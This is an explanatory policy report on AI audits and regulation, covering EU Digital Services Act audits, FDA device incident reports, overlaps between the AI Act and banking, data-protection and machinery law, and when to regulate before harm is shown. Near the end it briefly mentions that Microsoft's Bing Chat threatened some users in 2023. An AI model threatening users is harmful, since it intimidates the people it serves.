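The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms, including how they moderate and recommend content. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. As Google (2025) explains in its audit response, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments", or "negative" on each duty. For any opinion other than "positive", the auditor must recommend how to fix the problem, and the platform publishes a report on what it has done.

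Auditors under the Digital Services Act (DSA) find fault with almost every service. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* counted 19 services in the 2024 round, and every report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions. Of the 21 services that published reports on time in 2025, 19 received negative opinions, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, and the adult site Stripchat received a fully positive one. These results contrast with New York's partly because a DSA auditor has to decide whether the platform complied, whereas a New York auditor can simply report a ratio.

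The totals exaggerate how badly the platforms did, though, because the auditor assesses dozens of duties and a single failure can make the whole report negative. A negative opinion can also refer to a fault that no longer exists. Google's audit report on its app store has a separate category for faults that the company remedied during the audit period or under its published plan, so readers can distinguish them from faults that remain. Across all platforms, duties about content moderation drew the most negative opinions, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports*.

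KPMG, itself an audit firm, found that auditors in the first round sometimes issued disclaimers, meaning they gave no opinion. This can be the honest choice, since an auditor who never received the loan system's original tax returns should decline to say whether the system read them correctly. But a regulator then has no more evidence on that duty than before the audit.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was unusually willing to reach conclusions, and gave unfavourable findings even on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. X then replaced FTI with BDO instead of working to implement FTI's recommendations, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). Compact's count implies that X's 2025 report was also negative, despite the change of auditor. But other auditors will have noticed that a critical firm lost its client,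 which is the main danger when a company chooses and pays its own auditor.

Critics have also questioned the audits' methods. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) found that platforms had defined some of the benchmarks for their own compliance. For example, a platform that must handle complaints in a timely manner could define "timely" as within 30 days. An auditor who found an average of 29 days would report that the platform complies, although a user whose business account was blocked by mistake may have lost a month's income. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examined the reports of 19 platforms and search engines and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices. This weakens one of the main reasons for the audits, since researchers have often doubted whether platforms' published data are reliable and complete.

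However, KPMG found that most first-round auditors relied on substantive tests, alone or combined with tests of controls. A substantive test examines results, for example by sampling removed posts to see whether users received a reason. A test of controls examines whether the company has a procedure for sending reasons and follows it. These auditors therefore did more than confirm that policies existed.

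Evidence on harm is indirect and mixed. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms* describes a report that judged the platforms' protective measures effective despite the scale of the risks. Liberties, a civil liberties organisation, compared two rounds of the platforms' own risk reports and found no meaningful change in how the platforms described and addressed threats to elections and public debate. Neither judgment isolates the effect of the audits, which would be difficult because the duty covers all the largest platforms and smaller ones differ in too many ways to make a good comparison.

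### Why incident reports on medical devices miss faults

American rules for medical devices rely heavily on incident reports. A manufacturer must tell the FDA when its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. These reports can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, and they can lead to a recall. A recall may only involve correcting the software.

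Duties to report device failures to the FDA work best when someone can see that a device has failed. If an infusion pump stops, a nurse notices. But suppose an AI system helps radiologists read chest scans, and 1,000 of the scans it reads in a year show an early tumour (illustrative figures). It misses 100 of them. Most of those patients learn of the cancer months later, at another appointment, and their doctors may have no reason to look at the old scan again. If five of the misses lead to a report, the FDA does not learn of the other 95.

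Incident reports, like news stories about wrongly refused loans, can't show how common errors are, and some hospitals report more carefully than others. The number of recalls is also hard to interpret, since a manufacturer that looks hard for faults may recall more products than one that doesn't.

A fault may also be visible only in the error rate. If a system used to miss 5 per cent of tumours and now misses 10 per cent, no single miss proves that anything has changed, because the system always missed some. Hospitals could detect the increase by having a second radiologist reread a random sample of scans every month, much as the loan officers recheck the bank's decisions.

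### Continuous auditing has yet to show an effect on harm

None of the continuous-auditing projects described earlier has measured whether it reduces harm, and most have reported only prototypes or simulations. The monitoring at Clalit, the Israeli health care provider, did run in a working service, but detecting a shift in blood tests does not show that patients did better.

Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to start piloting the two highest assurance levels, which would be a good opportunity to measure effects as well as feasibility. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that when a continuous audit finds a fault in a system in use, operators have to correct it quickly, often too quickly to retrain the whole model. Operators therefore need ways to turn an audit finding directly into a smaller update, and a pilot that measured only how quickly the audit detected faults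 would not test this.

### Four outcomes

Diakopoulos (2026) argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits do not ensure accountability. They produce information that other people have to act on. An audit duty can therefore succeed or fail at four points: whether audits take place, whether they find faults, whether anyone corrects those faults, and whether the corrections reduce harm to people.

The last two are easy to confuse. Suppose an audit finds that the loan system misreads self-employed people's tax returns, and the bank responds by lending only to salaried applicants. The misread returns no longer cause wrong decisions, and the bank will do very well in its next audit. But self-employed people who would have repaid a loan can no longer get one, so the harm has grown.

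The evidence gets thinner with each step:

| Evidence | Audits done | Faults found | Faults corrected | Harm reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Null Compliance* | 18 reports from 391 employers | 9 of 386 ratios below 0.8 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Gerchick and colleagues | 116 audits in 44 reports | 53% of audits had a ratio below 0.8 | Reports too incomplete to tell | Not measured |
| State Comptroller's review | Published audits of 32 companies | At least 17 possible violations | City declined to investigate them all | Not measured |
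| Compact's count of DSA reports | 19 services in 2024, 21 in 2025 | 18 reports with negative conclusions, then 19 | Not shown by the count | Not shown by the count |
| Google's audit of its app store | One service | Yes | Yes, for some faults | Not shown by the audit |
| Incident reports on medical devices | Not an audit duty | Only those that people notice and report | Recalls show some corrections | Not shown by the number of reports |

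*Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't know whether the New York law has reduced or increased discrimination. Too many employers are missing from the public record, and those that do appear may be the ones with good results.

To measure whether audits reduce harm, a regulator needs a comparison, which is easiest to arrange before the duty begins. A regulator planning to require audits of loan systems at 40 banks could randomly choose 20 to start this year and have the rest start next year. Outside loan officers would recheck 400 random decisions at every bank at the beginning and end of the first year, but only the first 20 banks would see the results and have to act on them. If wrongful refusals fell further at those banks, and lending to the people concerned did not fall, the audits would probably be the cause.

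The officers may find a serious fault at one of the other 20 banks, and the regulator could hardly let that bank keep refusing good applicants for a year to protect the experiment. It should decide in advance the failure rate above which it will tell the bank, and accept that each warning makes the two groups a little more alike.

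## Aligning rules across sectors

When the loan system misread the electrician's tax return and refused her, several regulators had reason to take an interest. The AI Act authority would check whether the system was accurate enough. A banking supervisor would look at how the bank controls its models, and a data-protection authority would look at the wrong income figure. A consumer authority would check whether she could get an explanation, and an equality body would check whether the same fault affected women more often than men. Each can ask the bank for evidence, and they may well ask for different evidence or count errors differently.

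Cross-sectoral alignment means making such rules and demands compatible for the same AI system. Regulators can do this and still set different limits.

### One refusal under five sets of rules

This table simplifies the main EU duties. The AI Act's duties start to apply to credit scoring in December 2027.

| Rules | Testing | Records | Human review | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Accuracy, robustness and bias | Logs for at least six months; technical file for ten years | Trained staff must be able to oversee the system | Serious incidents, within 15 days at most |
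| Banking supervision | Regular validation of models | Models, data and manual overrides | Staff must understand models and be able to overrule them | Major IT incidents, normally within 24 hours |
| Data protection | Impact assessment for risky processing | Delete personal data once it is no longer needed | On request, if the decision was fully automated | Data breaches, within 72 hours |
| Consumer credit | Sound check of ability to repay | Written procedures for that check | Explanation and review on request | None |
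| Equal treatment | No set test | None set, but the bank may have to prove that it did not discriminate | None | None |
| **Overall** | **Partly duplicated** | **Conflict over how long to keep data** | **Duplicated, with different conditions** | **Duplicated for some events, missing for others** |

Human review is the clearest example of duplicated rules. Under data-protection law, the right to human review depends on a decision being fully automated, although the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives applicants a right to an explanation and a review whenever the assessment involved automated processing of their data, even if a loan officer signed the refusal. The AI Act requires human oversight whether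 or not anybody complains. A loan officer with ten minutes, the original documents and the authority to overrule the system could satisfy all three laws. If the bank builds three separate procedures instead, it pays for all three and the applicant has to work out which one to use.

To test whether the system treats ethnic groups equally, the bank also needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which data-protection law normally forbids it to process. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 widened an exception for this, so providers and deployers may now use such data to find and correct bias if no other data would do. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, and no other party may have access to it.

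On a strict reading, this shuts out the independent auditor. She could write the program that calculates approval rates by ethnic group, have the bank's staff run it, and receive only the totals. To check that they ran it properly, she could add 50 invented applicants whose group and result she knows and see whether the totals change as expected. She still couldn't inspect the real data, so her conclusion about bias would be weaker than her conclusion about accuracy.

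The largest gap concerns ordinary wrong decisions. In the earlier example, a supplier's update caused about 300 of them before the alarm. The bank has three duties to report incidents, but it could argue that none applied, because nobody stole any data, the service never went down, and the case may not have counted as a serious incident under the AI Act. The EU rules in the table also don't limit how long an applicant may have to wait when the fallback is overloaded.

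### Seven methods of alignment

Regulators can reduce these problems in several ways, listed here roughly from the least to the most intrusive:

| Method | Problem it solves | Cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common definitions | Regulators count the same event differently | Long negotiations; older court rulings become less useful | Two regulators report different error rates for one system |
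| Table of equivalent duties | Companies do the same work twice | Revision whenever either law changes | A duty counts as covered, but nobody performs it |
| One evidence file | Repeated requests for the same data | Tighter security; legal limits on reuse | Companies still get the same question in another format |
| One incident report | Several forms and deadlines for one event | A shared portal and rules on who sees what | An authority learns of an incident from the news |
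| Lead regulator | Nobody is clearly in charge | Other regulators lose influence | Cases outside the lead's own field go nowhere |
| Joint inspections | Repeated visits, each with a partial view | Scheduling; inspectors with different powers | Inspectors publish incompatible findings |
| Dispute procedure | Contradictory orders | Staff time and delay | Companies obey whichever order is cheaper |

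Definitions come first because the other methods depend on them. The AI Act's credit-scoring rules protect any individual, whereas consumer credit law protects only people who borrow for private purposes. Both apply if the electrician wants €12,000 for a new kitchen, but she may lose the consumer protections if she wants it for her work van, even though the system and the mistake are the same. Rewriting either law would take years. Regulators could agree sooner on the facts that every record must contain, such as the purpose of the loan, the income in the documents and the income the system extracted. Each regulator could then apply its own definition to the same record.

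The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common rules for EU bank supervisors, has already mapped equivalent duties in the AI Act and in banking and payments law. It found "no significant contradictions", according to Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions*. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports that the EBA wrote to the European Commission describing how financial law already addresses the Act's main requirements for credit scoring. But Linklaters also reports that the European Central Bank found only a few firms that effectively applied data-management standards and adapted them to AI models. So banking law can contain an equivalent duty that few banks perform well, and a table that compares only legal texts would not show this.

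Some equivalences have legal force. Under the July amendments, a high-risk system that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, under the conditions in that law, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product-safety laws protect people at least as well as the AI Act, so that it can limit duplicated duties. That power covers AI in regulated products but not loan systems.

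A shared evidence file could save the most work. Suppose four regulators each want a 400-case audit using their own definition of an error. At an hour per case, four separate audits take 1,600 hours. If loan officers instead check one set of 400 cases and spend ten extra minutes on each to record what all four regulators need, the work takes about 467 hours.

The law permits some of this sharing. A bank that has assessed a system's effects on data protection can now reuse the relevant parts in the AI Act's assessment of effects on fundamental rights. An equality body can request the documents it needs from the authority that enforces the AI Act, which must obtain them from the company if necessary. The European Banking Authority proposes a common approach to reducing duplicate requests in *The EBA consults on Guidelines on supervisory and resolution data requests*, which is open for comment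 until 31 January 2027. The proposal covers only authorities that supervise banks or wind up failing ones, so it would not stop a data-protection authority from asking the bank for the same file again.

Limits on reusing information are a harder obstacle. The European Union allows its AI Office to use information from its investigations of AI systems only for the purposes of the AI Act. Officials may move evidence between cases under the AI Act and the Digital Services Act only if the company agrees. These limits keep a company's answers to one regulator from being used against it elsewhere. They also mean that one regulator can know about a problem while the one with the power to act on it does not.

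In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single portal for incident reports under several EU laws, including those on data breaches and IT incidents in finance. Authorities could still set different deadlines. The bank could file the basic facts within 24 hours, then add the details each authority needs before that authority's deadline.

A lead regulator gives a bank one main contact. For a bank's own loan system, the AI Act gives this role to the financial supervisor, which knows the bank well. However, the supervisor usually cares most about keeping banks solvent, and wrongly refusing a loan costs a bank only some lost interest. To see whether the supervisor takes wrongful refusals seriously, outsiders could compare the number of such complaints it investigates with the number it receives.

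Which regulator leads can also depend on who built the system. If a company sold a finished loan system based on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise the company, but the financial supervisor would still supervise the bank using the system. Neither would see the whole problem if the model misread tax returns and the bank's reviewers failed to notice.

Joint inspections would help in such a case. The AI Office may appoint auditors and investigators from national authorities, if those authorities agree, and must share their findings with the relevant authorities. One team could then examine the model's release notes and the decisions reviewers made in forty seconds, all in the same week.

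If a national authority suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision, it can ask the office to act. The office must say within four months whether it will, and give reasons if it won't. This procedure settles who acts, but it doesn't resolve conflicting orders, such as when a data-protection authority tells a bank to delete old tax returns and the financial supervisor tells it to keep them. A sensible temporary rule would be to lock the files so that nobody can use or destroy them until the two authorities agree.

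### What a bank can fold into its existing controls

Banks already have risk committees, model validators and internal auditors. The AI Act therefore treats a bank that follows the governance rules in financial law as meeting most of the quality-management requirements for providers. The bank must still meet the Act's requirements for risk management, monitoring after release, and procedures for reporting serious incidents. It may combine the first two with its existing procedures, and it can keep its logs and technical documents in the files that financial law already requires.

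A bank that buys its system has even less to add, because as a deployer it meets the Act's monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial law. How much this protects applicants depends on what those rules lead the bank to check.

Model validators usually check whether borrowers default about as often as the model predicted. The electrician never received a loan, so she can't appear in that comparison. The validators could report excellent results every quarter while the system refused hundreds of people like her. Before relying on existing controls, the bank should at least have the validators review a random sample of refusals, check extracted figures against the original documents, and calculate a separate failure rate for each group covered by a claim. The existing committee can receive the results and the audit department can check them. Linklaters reports that banks are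 making inventories of their AI systems and assessing their own compliance, so this is a good time to find such omissions.

### Why machinery moved

Annex I of the EU's AI Act sets out two arrangements for AI in regulated products. For products in Section A, including medical devices, toys and radio equipment, the Act's high-risk requirements apply alongside the product's own safety law. For products in Section B, the requirements take effect only once lawmakers or the Commission have built them into the sector's own rules. Cars and aircraft have been in Section B from the start.

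In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to move every product in Section A to Section B. DIGITALEUROPE's *Q&A* (2026), an industry association's defence of the plan, argued that manufacturers faced two overlapping sets of rules that defined terms such as "risk" and "safety component" differently. It also pointed to a shortage of notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess products. Only about 20 of the 44 that assess medical devices intended to seek approval to assess them under the AI Act as well.

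The plan had many opponents. TÜV AI.Lab, a German testing organisation, found that 11 of the 12 laws in Section A contained no requirements specific to AI. A trade association for testing companies warned of a regulatory vacuum lasting five to ten years. In April, 32 organisations, including consumer groups and associations of doctors and hospitals, signed an open letter against the plan. The trade-union federation industriAll Europe wrote that the Act already had ways to prevent duplicate paperwork.

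Both sides had a financial interest, since testing companies earn fees from assessments, as DIGITALEUROPE pointed out, and DIGITALEUROPE's own members pay those fees. DIGITALEUROPE also overstated the duplication. In one answer it said that manufacturers must run two separate assessments that cannot be merged, but in a later one it acknowledged that the Act places the AI requirements inside the sector's own assessment. Its other complaints were better founded. Too few notified bodies could do the combined assessment, the technical standards were late, and nobody had removed the overlap between the requirements themselves.

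The May deal moved only machinery. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) welcomed it and claimed it would save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicated costs in the first year. This figure is an upper limit and comes from an interested party. Parliament approved the final text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

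The official reasons for moving machinery out of Section A were the "specific nature of machinery" and the need for simpler rules. Neither explains why medical devices stayed there. DIGITALEUROPE complained that medical devices face the same overlap, and its argument that a strict sector law makes a second layer of rules unnecessary applies to them at least as well. The difference in treatment seems to result more from negotiation than from the products' risks.

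The amendments did give medical devices some relief. Until 28 January 2028, notified bodies for products in Section A may assess AI systems before applying for approval under the AI Act, if they already meet certain conditions on independence and expertise. Organisations that need approval under both laws can make one application where the sector's law provides for it. The amendments also make clear that a manufacturer doesn't have to choose an outside assessment just because its product contains AI.

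### Does the change leave a gap?

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a machinery manufacturer will in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by law. These acts must reflect the AI Act's high-risk requirements and its duties on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. They must also ensure a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a plain-language guide, therefore describes the protection as "relocated" rather than dropped.

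Trade unions are less confident. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, which sets out the European Trade Union Confederation's view, describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person stepping out from behind boxes. The emergency brake does not engage, and no record shows why. The article argues that the Machinery Regulation currently contains no equivalent AI rules and that the transfer leaves workers without them until 2028.

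The first objection needs some qualification, because under the new calendar the high-risk requirements for AI in other regulated products also start on 2 August 2028. Until then, a worker beside an AI forklift is no worse off than a patient with an AI medical device. The second objection is only partly right. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires an outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour, as well as records of how such systems make safety-related decisions. It covers training data and bias much less.

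The difference between the two arrangements will matter if the Commission is late. The AI Act's requirements start automatically for medical devices, but for machinery they start only once the delegated acts are in force. Parliament and the governments have two months to object to the acts and can extend this by another two, so the Commission should adopt them by early April 2028. Manufacturers would want them much earlier, because they can't redesign a braking system in four months. If Parliament or the governments object, the Commission has to start again, and no AI Act requirements apply to machinery in the meantime.

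Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply with the Machinery Regulation. Social Europe is right that these standards can't fill a legal gap, because a standard can't oblige anyone to meet a requirement that isn't yet in the law.

There is also a gap in employers' duties. The AI Act requires employers who use high-risk systems to assign people to oversee them, to keep logs, and to tell workers' representatives before introducing them. These duties no longer apply to a system that is high-risk only as part of a machine. They are also missing from the provisions that the delegated acts must reflect, which deal mainly with manufacturers. Workplace-safety law still requires employers to consult workers about new equipment, but the Commission should say how the remaining duties will continue. If the forklift's software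 also rates drivers' performance, that use is high-risk in its own right and the AI Act still applies to it.

The unions also fear that lawmakers will narrow the definition of a safety component. Under the amended Act, a system for comfort or efficiency counts as a safety component only if its failure would endanger health or safety. The forklift's emergency brake clearly qualifies. VDMA, the German machinery makers' association, had wanted the definition to exclude components that a machine needs to function, unless ordinary ones could replace them. That might have excluded a driverless forklift's navigation software, which also keeps the forklift from hitting people. VDMA had also said it would rather keep the original Act than accept a halfway solution that caused more confusion.

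Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules* reports that ten governments, including those of Germany and France, asked the EU to clarify how the AI Act overlaps with machinery law. It also reports that a planned review of EU digital laws could lead to further changes. Before moving another product group, lawmakers could wait to see whether the machinery rules arrive on time.

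### What changed for aviation

Aircraft were already in Section B, so the change for aviation was smaller. The AI Act already required the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when writing certain aviation rules, but it omitted some of the articles under which the Commission writes them. The European Union extended this obligation to seven more articles, which cover areas such as air operations and aerodromes. It called this a technical correction and left the existing aviation authorities and certification procedures in place.

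Machinery rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements by a fixed date, whereas aviation rules need only take them into account, with no deadline. Aviation authorities have long experience certifying safety-critical software, which is a reason to trust them with more discretion. But the public can't easily tell whether the authorities rejected a requirement for good reasons or ignored it. When they leave out a requirement, they should publish the reason.

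### The EU, the UK and the US

The EU has a general AI law, the AI Act, on top of its sector laws. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Loan applicants, patients and job candidates will then have some of the same basic protections. Aligning the Act with every sector has taken longer than planned, and companies have had to prepare for requirements that then changed.

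In 2023 the British government chose to leave AI to existing regulators, and so far no general AI law has replaced this approach. The regulators for competition, communications, data protection and financial conduct coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. They share research and plan joint work, and in 2024 they began a pilot that gave companies informal advice on questions involving more than one of them. If the electrician had applied to a British bank, the forum would have connected the financial-conduct and data-protection regulators. The equality regulator and the authority that supervises banks' soundness are not members. Each member keeps its own legal powers, so the forum cannot settle disputes. The forum costs little to run and is flexible, but it depends on its members' willingness to cooperate.

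The United States divides the work between federal agencies and states. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives refused applicants a right to specific reasons, and several federal agencies supervise banks, depending on the bank's size and type. States and cities add their own AI rules, such as New York City's bias audits and the Illinois audits of frontier developers described earlier. Colorado passed a law in 2024 on AI in important decisions, including lending, but then postponed it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an order cannot repeal them, and states have continued to pass new ones.

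American states can try different rules, which could provide the comparisons that researchers lacked in New York. The differences burden companies that operate in many states and leave applicants with protection that depends on where they live.

For the loan system, the three arrangements currently differ less than their designs suggest. In all three places, the electrician still relies mainly on banking, data-protection, consumer and equality laws, most of them written without today's AI in mind. The EU's bank supervisors and data-protection authorities could therefore start sharing evidence now, without waiting for December 2027.

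### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

International standards can align practice across countries without a treaty or a new law. The best-known AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It describes a management system, meaning how an organisation sets goals for its AI, assigns responsibility, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects problems. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard. Certificates usually last three years, with a shorter check every year.

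The certificate covers how the organisation manages its AI, and the organisation chooses many of the goals itself. Suppose the bank aims for a failure rate below 10 per cent, measures 8 per cent, records the result and discusses it at a meeting. It could keep its certificate, although the system fails far more often than the conformance claim allows. An auditor who wants to know how the system treats self-employed applicants still has to check their cases.

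The certificate is useful as part of a shared evidence file. It can show a regulator in another country that the bank has named someone responsible for the loan system and has a procedure for handling complaints. The certificate could therefore replace part of the yearly governance review, though not the 400-case audit. Regulators should also check the certificate's scope, because a bank may have certified its customer-service chatbot but not its loan system.

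ISO/IEC 42001 also doesn't give companies a presumption that they comply with the AI Act. Only harmonised standards do that, and European standards bodies have drafted a separate one for the Act's quality-management duty. But DIGITALEUROPE expects the general harmonised AI standards to cover only part of the Act's requirements and says they may not suit every sector, which is one reason it wants sector committees to adapt them.

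### When sectors should differ

Uniform rules are easier to learn and compare, and they make it harder for one industry to lobby for a weak version, but sector regulators know which failures matter and which checks are practical. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief based partly on interviews, favours a more sector-specific approach to prevent double regulation, while closing loopholes and keeping strong safeguards. According to the brief, simplification need not mean deregulation. Whether it does in practice depends on which parts of the rules vary by sector.

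Some parts of the rules have little reason to vary between sectors. A bank, a hospital and a forklift manufacturer can all record which version of a system made a decision, draw test cases at random, state when a claim expires and report how uncertain a result is. If each sector invents its own format for these, safety doesn't improve, and an auditor who moves from hospitals to banks has to learn new formats.

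The permitted failure rate should vary, because the harm does. The loan system may fail up to 5 per cent of the time, since a refused applicant can ask for a review and may still get her loan. A forklift that failed to detect one person in twenty would be unacceptable. Suppose the limit for the forklift is one failure in 10,000 encounters, with the same 2.5 per cent chance of false certification. If no failures occur, the number of tests needed is

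$$n = \frac{\ln 0.025}{\ln(1 - 0.0001)} \approx 36{,}900$$

compared with 72 for the loan system. Nobody can have 36,900 people step in front of a forklift, so manufacturers need dummies, simulations and an independent brake that works when the AI fails. A machinery expert is better placed than a general AI regulator to judge whether a dummy resembles a worker in a dark jacket.

It also makes sense for rules to differ when sectors differ in how quickly people notice an error, whether they can reverse it, and what happens when the system is switched off. A bank can hold a refusal for two days while someone checks it, but an aircraft's software has to keep working, or hand over safely, until the plane lands.

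National differences can also be deliberate. Article 2 of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, lets member states adopt rules on employers' use of AI that protect workers better than the Act does. A country with many automated warehouses might use this to require monthly brake tests. Anyone who wants a different rule should name the feature of the sector or country that justifies it, and "specific nature" is too vague a reason.

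## Deciding whether to regulate before harm is shown

Suppose the bank starts using its loan system to lower existing customers' credit limits when it predicts that they will soon struggle to pay. Nobody has shown that this causes harm, but it might. A customer who loses her overdraft in a bad month may then miss her rent, and the missed payment would make the prediction look correct. The regulator can write a rule now or wait until cases like hers appear.

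### How the two approaches differ

| | Reactive rule-making | Anticipatory regulation |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | Complaints, a scandal, a court case or an audit finding | A forecast, a new use or an early test result |
| Evidence needed | Cases of harm, and a link to the system | A plausible way for harm to arise, and a plan for finding out whether it does |
| Who pays if the regulator is wrong | People harmed while it waited | Companies that follow an unnecessary rule, and customers who miss a useful product |
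| How it ends | Often only when somebody campaigns for repeal | A planned review keeps, changes or drops the rule |

The harm from waiting to regulate is usually easier to see than the harm from an unnecessary rule. A customer who missed her rent can complain to a newspaper. But if an unnecessary rule stops the bank from offering a tool that would have kept people out of debt, those people never learn that the tool would have helped them.

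*The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation* (Ahern, 2025) describes how regulators waited with cryptocurrencies. Before 2017 they considered the underlying technology too immature to regulate in financial markets. A boom in new coins made them reconsider, and the collapse of the trading platform FTX in late 2022 convinced many that the sector needed regulation. The EU adopted its rules in 2023, too late to protect FTX's customers. But rules written in 2016 might well not have covered the new coins at all.

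Anticipatory regulation differs from the precautionary principle, which in its strict form keeps a product off the market until its maker shows that it is safe. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) compares this default to a red light and innovation without prior permission to a green one, with many hybrids in between. Under strict precaution, the bank could not cut any limits until it had proved the cuts harmless, and it would be hard to prove that without making some cuts. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, also object that the principle gives little guidance on what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the risks.

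Anticipatory regulation can stop short of a ban. A regulator might allow the cuts for a year, have people review each one, and count how many they stop. It might also decide not to make a rule yet. Ahern notes that a government looking ahead may at first only put staff and money into understanding a technology.

Updating rules frequently isn't enough either. A legislature that amended its lending law every month in response to headlines would act quickly, but still after the harm.

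### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge described why it is difficult to time regulation. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, the technology has become part of the economy and daily life, and changing it is slow and expensive. Ahern gives the large internet platforms as an example of this late stage. The OECD's *Regulating for the future* adds that people accept rules more readily while a technology is young.

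A mature system can be at both stages at once. The bank has used its system for loan decisions for years, so an auditor can measure the failure rate, but the bank can't switch the system off without creating a long queue. Nobody knows how the system's cuts to credit limits affect customers, but the bank could stop making them tomorrow.

The regulator should therefore look at each use separately, even when the software is the same. It can hold loan decisions to a measured limit while treating the credit-limit cuts as a new technology. Some evidence from the loan audits carries over, such as how often the system misreads an income, but those audits can't show what happens to someone who suddenly loses her overdraft.

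The bank can also make late changes less disruptive by keeping more loan officers. Deciding all 40,000 applications by hand would take nine more officers, or about 15,000 hours of work a year. At €50 an hour, this would cost €750,000, or about €19 per application. Few banks would pay that much for staff they seldom need, but even three extra officers would double the number of applications the fallback can handle. Regulators can most easily require this before the bank has let its experienced officers go.

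### What it costs to wait

A simple calculation with illustrative figures shows what the choice depends on. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the automatic cuts do serious harm, which would cost customers across the country €60 million a year. A rule requiring a person to review every cut would prevent all of this harm and cost banks €10 million a year.

If the regulator waits for proof and the rule arrives after three years, the expected loss over those years, in millions of euros, is

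$$0.2 \times 60 \times 3 = 36$$

An early rule that nobody ever reviews costs $3 \times 10 = 30$. If the regulator reviews the rule after one year and correctly drops it when it proves unnecessary, the banks pay for the second and third years only if the harm is real:

$$10 + 0.2 \times 20 = 14$$

The regulator may put the probability of harm at some value $p$ other than 20 per cent. Waiting then costs $180p$, the unreviewed rule costs 30, and the reviewed rule costs $10 + 20p$. The early rule is cheaper than waiting when $p$ is above about 17 per cent without a review, or about 6 per cent with one. A regulator that reliably drops unnecessary rules can justify acting on much less likely harms.

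Many regulators don't. The OECD describes a "regulate-and-forget" mindset, in which they adopt a rule and then fail to monitor or update it, and finds that its members still lag in evaluating rules after adoption. Rules also seldom work perfectly. The next table keeps the 20 per cent probability and varies the rest:

| What happens | Expected cost over three years (€ million) |
|---|---|
| Early rule, correct review after one year | 14 |
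| Early rule, review takes place only half the time | 22 |
| Early rule, never reviewed | 30 |
| Rule prevents half the harm, correct review after one year | 32 |
| Early rule lapses after one year, whatever the evidence | 34 |
| Rule arrives after three years | 36 |
| Rule prevents half the harm, never reviewed | 48 |

A rule that prevents half the harm is worse than waiting if it isn't reviewed. An unreviewed rule has to prevent more than 83 per cent of the harm to be better than waiting, compared with 39 per cent for a rule with a correct review. Automatic expiry isn't a good substitute for a review, because it also removes the rules that people need.

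It can be hard to review a rule correctly, because a rule that works prevents the harm that would show it was needed. If no customer suffers in the first year, the rule may have prevented the harm, or there may have been none to prevent. The human reviewers can help by recording every cut they stop and why. A complete ban would leave no such record, so the regulator would have to look at countries that allowed the cuts.

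The cost of waiting also depends on how long it takes to prove harm. If the regulator could prove the harm and adopt the rule within one year, waiting would cost $0.2 \times (60 + 20) = 16$, almost as little as the best early rule. Faster detection can therefore replace some early regulation, which is a strong argument for continuous auditing.

The calculation gives equal weight to a euro lost by a customer who can't pay her rent and a euro a bank spends on staff. A regulator that gave the customer's euro twice the weight would act at about half the probability of harm.

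### How much evidence to demand

People who work on AI policy call this problem the "evidence dilemma", and they disagree about how much evidence a rule needs. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence for risks before adopting "highly committal policy". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied that too high a standard can make the evidence harder to get.

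The table supports Bommasani's caution about rules that are hard to undo, since its worst outcome is a weak rule that nobody reviews. Bommasani and his co-authors also wanted research on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people already face. Suppose bank employees using older methods already caused €50 million of harm a year by cutting the wrong customers' limits. The AI system would then add only €10 million, and a rule costing €10 million that removed this extra harm would only break even, even if the harm were certain.

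Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure easily. And a good record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. With a one in ten risk on each mission, a shuttle would still complete nine in a row about 39 per cent of the time.

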